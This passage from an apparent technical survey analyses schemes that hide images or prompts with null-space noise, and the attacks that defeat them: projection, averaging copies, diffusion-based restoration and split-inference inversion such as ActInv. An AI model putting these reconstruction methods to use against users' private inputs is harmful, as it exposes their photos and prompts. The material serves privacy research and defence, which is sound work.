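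A perturbation in a low-sensitivity subspace is just as easy to remove. The opponent deletes everything in the directions the owner used, including the original image's content there. If a ViT-Base nearly ignores only two of the 768 directions in each patch, the recovered image has a PSNR of about 38 dB under the same assumption and looks almost identical to the original.

At the other extreme, the row space of Li and Short's digit network has only 32 of 784 dimensions. Projecting onto it removes the cover image and leaves a faded copy of the hidden digit's row-space component. People can't read this copy, but the opponent can run the network on it to get the digit's class.

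### Infinitely many possible originals

A protected image can be split into an original image and a harmless perturbation in infinitely many ways. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that even an attacker who has the network's weights can't determine the original without knowing the perturbation's size and direction.

The algebra is correct. In the example, every image of the form (s, 0.7 - s, 0.7 + s) gives the layer's output (0.7, 1.4), so an attacker can't tell from the output that s is 0.2. But these images are similar, because the pixel limits keep s between 0 and 0.3. An attacker who guesses that s is 0.15 is off by at most 0.15 in any pixel.

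The attacker can do better by assuming that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, which makes some of the infinitely many images that fit the output more likely than others. Minimising the sum of squared differences between neighbours gives s = 0.175 and the image (0.175, 0.525, 0.875), which is within 0.025 of the original in every pixel.

If the original came from an ordinary image file, which stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, the number of candidates is finite. In the example, about 77 images remain. With other weights, there may be only one. A layer that adds a thousandth of the second pixel to the first turns the levels 51 and 128 into 51.128, which reveals both.

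By a rough count, the altered ResNet's 2,560 first-layer outputs could identify a CIFAR-10 image uniquely, although finding the image might take far too much computation. The image consists of 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits, and the outputs, at about 24 bits each in 32-bit arithmetic, have room for about 61,440 bits. Li and Short's 32 outputs have room for only about 768 bits, too few to identify every possible picture of 784 pixels.

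By the same reasoning, Bradshaw's distorted digits are at risk. Six numbers specify a Möbius transformation, so an attacker without the weights could search for the six that turn the distorted picture back into something that looks like an ordinary digit.

### Filling in the missing part

In split inference, the user's device runs the first few layers of a network and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes how attacks on these features have improved. Early attacks searched for an image that matched the features and varied little between neighbouring pixels. Low variation is only a crude guide to what photographs look like, and later attacks got considerably better results by using a trained network to keep the search among natural-looking images.

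This knowledge matters when the layer has discarded a lot of information. *ARES* (2026) concerns attacks on federated learning, in which users train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. The pseudoinverse alone didn't reproduce the users' images accurately, because too many solutions fit.

Image restoration has the same problem. A blurred or shrunken photograph y = Ax contains only the row part of the original x, where A now describes the blurring or shrinking. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*, fill in the rest with a diffusion model, a network that creates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Any image that fits y has the form

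x̂ = A⁺y + (I - A⁺A)x̄,

where x̄ can be any image. The first term is the known row part. The second is the null part of x̄, which the diffusion model chooses. The method, DDNM, repeats three steps:

1. The diffusion model estimates the clean picture from the current noisy one.
2. DDNM replaces the row part of this estimate with the known row part and keeps its null part.
3. DDNM adds back slightly less noise than before.

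In the three-pixel example, suppose the estimate is (0.25, 0.45, 0.65). Its null part is (0.15, -0.15, 0.15), and adding the known row part (0, 0.7, 0.7) gives (0.15, 0.55, 0.85). The result fits the layer's output exactly, as will every later estimate. The diffusion model doesn't need to be trained for the particular matrix, so an attacker could in principle use a network's first-layer operator as A.

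The next table shows the PSNR that Wang, Yu and Zhang report for 256 by 256 ImageNet photographs. A Walsh–Hadamard coefficient is calculated by adding some of the pixel values and subtracting the rest.

| What the restorer has | Row part alone (dB) | After DDNM (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| The picture at a quarter of its width and height | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| A quarter of its Walsh–Hadamard coefficients | 15.7 | 21.7 |
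| All pixels not covered by text | 14.5 | 32.1 |

A larger row space normally helps, but its directions also matter. Shrinking the picture to a sixteenth of its numbers gives a better result than keeping a quarter of the coefficients, because the small picture keeps the smooth patterns that make up most of a photograph. The result also depends on the type of image and the method. For faces, a tenth of the coefficients gave 15.7 dB with DDNM, but 26.3 dB with an improved version that repeatedly goes back several steps and corrects them.

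These tests used standard forms of damage and did not include the first layers of classifiers. But the altered ResNet's row space has five-sixths of the input's dimensions, and that of a ViT-Base with 32 by 32 patches has a quarter. Trained first layers also tend to respond to patterns found in photographs, so restoration should work better for them than for the Walsh–Hadamard coefficients. When the row space is very small, the diffusion model has to fill in more of the picture and could produce a convincing face that belongs to the wrong person. Even then, the network would give the same output for the restored picture as for the original, so the picture would normally be right about whatever the network was trained to recognise.

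### Several copies of the same image

An opponent who has several protected copies of an image can sometimes recover the original's null part, which projection can't do, and doesn't need the weights. If the noise in each copy is independent and averages zero, averaging the copies cancels it. Suppose the owner of the three-pixel image releases it four times, adding 0.1, -0.2, 0.06 and 0 times v. The average is (0.19, 0.51, 0.89), off by 0.01 in each pixel. Averaging n copies raises the PSNR by 10 log₁₀(n) dB, so 100 copies at 10 dB give an image at 30 dB.

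Subtracting one protected copy of a picture from another removes the picture and leaves the difference between two null vectors. If the null space has d dimensions, d + 1 independently protected copies are normally enough to recover all of it, which means 513 copies for the altered ResNets and two for the three-pixel layer. The opponent can then remove the noise from every other image the owner has protected for the same model.

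Releasing copies for different models is even more dangerous. An owner who wants to use an image with two models might release x + 0.1v = (0.3, 0.4, 1.0) for the original model and x + 0.1w = (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) for the unrelated model, whose null vector is w = (1, 1, -1). The difference between the copies is (0, -0.2, 0.2). The only way to write this as a multiple of v minus a multiple of w is 0.1v - 0.1w, so an opponent who knows both null vectors can subtract the noise and recover x exactly. This works whenever the two null spaces have no direction in common.

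A similar problem would arise within a single image if the owner added the same tile of noise to every patch of a vision transformer's input. An opponent could average all the patches and subtract the result from each one. This would cancel the tile completely, whatever its strength, and leave the original picture minus its average patch. In most photographs, the average patch is close to a uniform colour. The opponent would need only the patch size, not the weights or a second copy. Giving each patch its own random noise would prevent this attack.

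To keep averaging from removing the noise, an owner could generate it from the image and a secret key, so that every copy of an image gets the same noise. This wouldn't protect a video, because consecutive frames are nearly the same but would get different noise. Replacing the null part, as Li and Short do, is safer because none of the copies contains the hidden image's null part, so averaging copies with different covers only averages the covers.

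### Tests of non-transferable examples

Wang and colleagues tested whether a restoration network, SR-ResNet, could recover their protected images. They trained one version with the Noise2Noise method, to turn one protected image into another. Noise2Noise normally uses two noisy copies of the same picture. The network can't predict the second copy's noise, so its best prediction is the clean picture. They trained another version directly on pairs of protected and clean images. The table gives the PSNR before and after restoration.

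| Noise | Before (dB) | Trained on noisy pairs (dB) | Trained with clean images (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 15.8 | 33.5 | 35.9 |
| Non-transferable | 10.2 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Non-transferable, attacker has the model | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 |

The network removed most of the Gaussian noise but almost none of the non-transferable noise. The comparison is unequal, though, because the Gaussian noise was only about half as strong. The non-transferable noise was also about three times as strong as in the main accuracy tests, which used 20 dB, so the result doesn't show how well images at 20 dB resist restoration.

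The low scores also suggest that the training went wrong. For a photograph whose pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25, a uniform grey picture of the right brightness scores about 12 dB. A network trained on clean images should learn to do at least that well, even if it can recover nothing from the noisy input. Unless the test pictures had unusually high contrast, 10.9 dB is stronger evidence of poor training than of effective protection.

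SR-ResNet is a general restoration network, and the test didn't include projection. An attacker with the model can first project out the low-sensitivity directions, although Wang and colleagues expect resizing and compression to make the recovery imperfect. They assume that attackers without the model can't reliably estimate these directions, because doing so would require either the first-layer weights or millions of queries.

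The protected images themselves may provide the estimate. All the noise lies in the same few directions, so protected images vary far more in those directions than ordinary photographs do. For example, if one protected image is x + 10v = (10.2, -9.5, 10.9) and another is (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) - 8v = (-7.4, 8.4, -7.7), their difference is (17.6, -17.9, 18.6), almost a multiple of v. With many images, principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, would make the estimate more precise. At 20 dB, noise confined to two directions of a 768-dimensional patch is about eight times as large in each of them as the photograph's component in an average direction. The owner can make this harder by using more directions, weaker noise or a different model for each batch of images.

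### Discarding the null part

A user can keep the null part from a server by leaving it out. *Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks* (Samragh, Triastcyn and colleagues, 2021) does this for split inference. The user's device runs the first layers, splits the features into a row part and a null part for the server's first layer, and sends only the row part. The server's answer stays exactly the same.

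The user can also remove some of the row part if a small change in the output is acceptable. The method sets components to zero, starting with those that have the smallest singular values, until the change in the layer's output reaches a chosen limit. Samragh and colleagues prove that this order is best if the features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and they train the network to bring its features closer to meeting these conditions. Sending fewer components also saves bandwidth.

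Samragh and colleagues tested the method against an adversary who knew both parts of the network, as well as the training data and the disguise. The server's task was, for example, to recognise a smile, and the adversary tried to infer something else from the same features, such as the person's gender or whether they wore lipstick. Discarding the null part made these guesses less accurate without reducing accuracy on the main task, and removing more components made the guesses even less accurate. The method did little to hide high cheekbones or an open mouth, because these usually accompany a smile. They didn't test whether an adversary could reconstruct the image.

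Against an opponent who has the weights, adding null noise can't protect the input better than discarding its null part. The opponent can project the noisy image onto the row space and get exactly what the user would have sent after discarding the null part. Adding noise may protect less, because the noisy image still contains the original's null part. Suppose the opponent receives (0.3, 0.4, 1.0) and knows that the user never adds or subtracts more than 0.1v. The original's multiple of v must then lie between 0.2 and 0.3. If the user had sent only the row part, the opponent could only infer that the multiple lies between 0 and 0.3.

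Noise is useful only against people and other models. Discarding the null part may not disguise a photograph from them at all, because the row part can look much like the original.

### Evidence from split inference

The row part of an image and the first layer's output contain the same information, because anyone with the weights can compute one from the other. A server that has the weights therefore learns as much from an image with null noise as it would if the user ran the first layer and sent the output. Attacks on split inference show how much a server can learn from that output.

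Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, point out that features leak more when the user's device runs fewer layers. Their defence for image networks, designed for this case, removes the low-frequency patterns that people rely on most, trains the user's layers to produce similar features for different images, and then adds noise. They tested it on a ResNet-18, with only the first convolutional layer on the user's device by default.

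On CIFAR-10, keeping 54 of the 64 frequency components gave an accuracy of 73.3%, and the attacker's reconstructions had a mean squared error of 0.084. Keeping 41 lowered the accuracy to 69.1% and raised the error to 0.150. With only 18, the network did no better than guessing, and the error was 0.249. So even at 73.3% accuracy, the attacker's error was still only about a third of its value with 18 components. Null noise avoids this loss of accuracy because it doesn't alter the row part, so it also can't hide anything there.

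Defences that do alter the features can also fail against a better attacker. *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested defences that add noise, drop features at random or train the network to resist reconstruction. The attacker could query the user's part of the network but not read its weights. The attacker trained an undefended substitute network, then a second network to turn the disguised features into the substitute's clean ones, and a third to turn those into images. This attack improved on the earlier one by 74.2%.

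Running more layers on the user's device helps, but attacks have improved. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses a pretrained diffusion model to reconstruct images from the deep layers of large vision models. The diffusion model guides the search towards realistic pictures that produce the observed features, and the results closely resemble the originals.

The list of possible tokens helps an attacker narrow down the text a user entered, much as knowledge of natural images helps with photographs. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked language models whose first five blocks run on the user's device. The server, which has all the weights, starts with random embeddings and adjusts them until those five blocks produce the features it received. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest one in the model's table. Across ten models and two sets of prompts,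 one of them medical, this attack (ActInv) recovered between 92% and 99.9% of the tokens. For an eight-billion-parameter model, it took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card.

Ordinary noise protected the prompts only when it was strong enough to ruin the answers. On one small model, ActInv still recovered 87% of the tokens with noise of strength 0.1. At strength 1, it recovered 3%, but the model's answers were useless. Fan and colleagues designed noise that disrupts the reconstruction while changing the answer as little as possible. In their printed example at the highest setting, ActInv returned gibberish while the model still answered the question. But a server that can generate answers from the disguised features could also instruct the model to repeat the prompt, which is also a threat to OSNIP.

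### What each scheme withstands

The table compares how well the schemes hide the original input from a person who looks at the protected input, the operator of another model, and an opponent who has the intended model's weights.

| Scheme | Person | Another model | Opponent with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the null space (Chen and colleagues) | Weak disguise; no test with people | Not tested as a way to hide images | Fails: projection returns the row part |
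| Cover image in the null space (Li and Short) | Works in examples; photographs look noisy | Not tested | Reveals the class and the row part, but not the null part |
| Non-transferable examples (Wang and colleagues) | Strong noise hides the picture | Works in most image tests; fails if the attacker can remove the noise | Fails: projection removes the noise |
| Distorted digits (Bradshaw) | Works in examples | Partial: 54% accuracy | Not tested; a search over six numbers may undo it |
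| Null part discarded (Samragh and colleagues) | Not tested | Limits guesses about other attributes | Same; reconstruction not tested |
| Disguised prompts (Cao and colleagues) | Hides the text | Not tested | Partial: attacks without the key recovered up to 50% of tokens |
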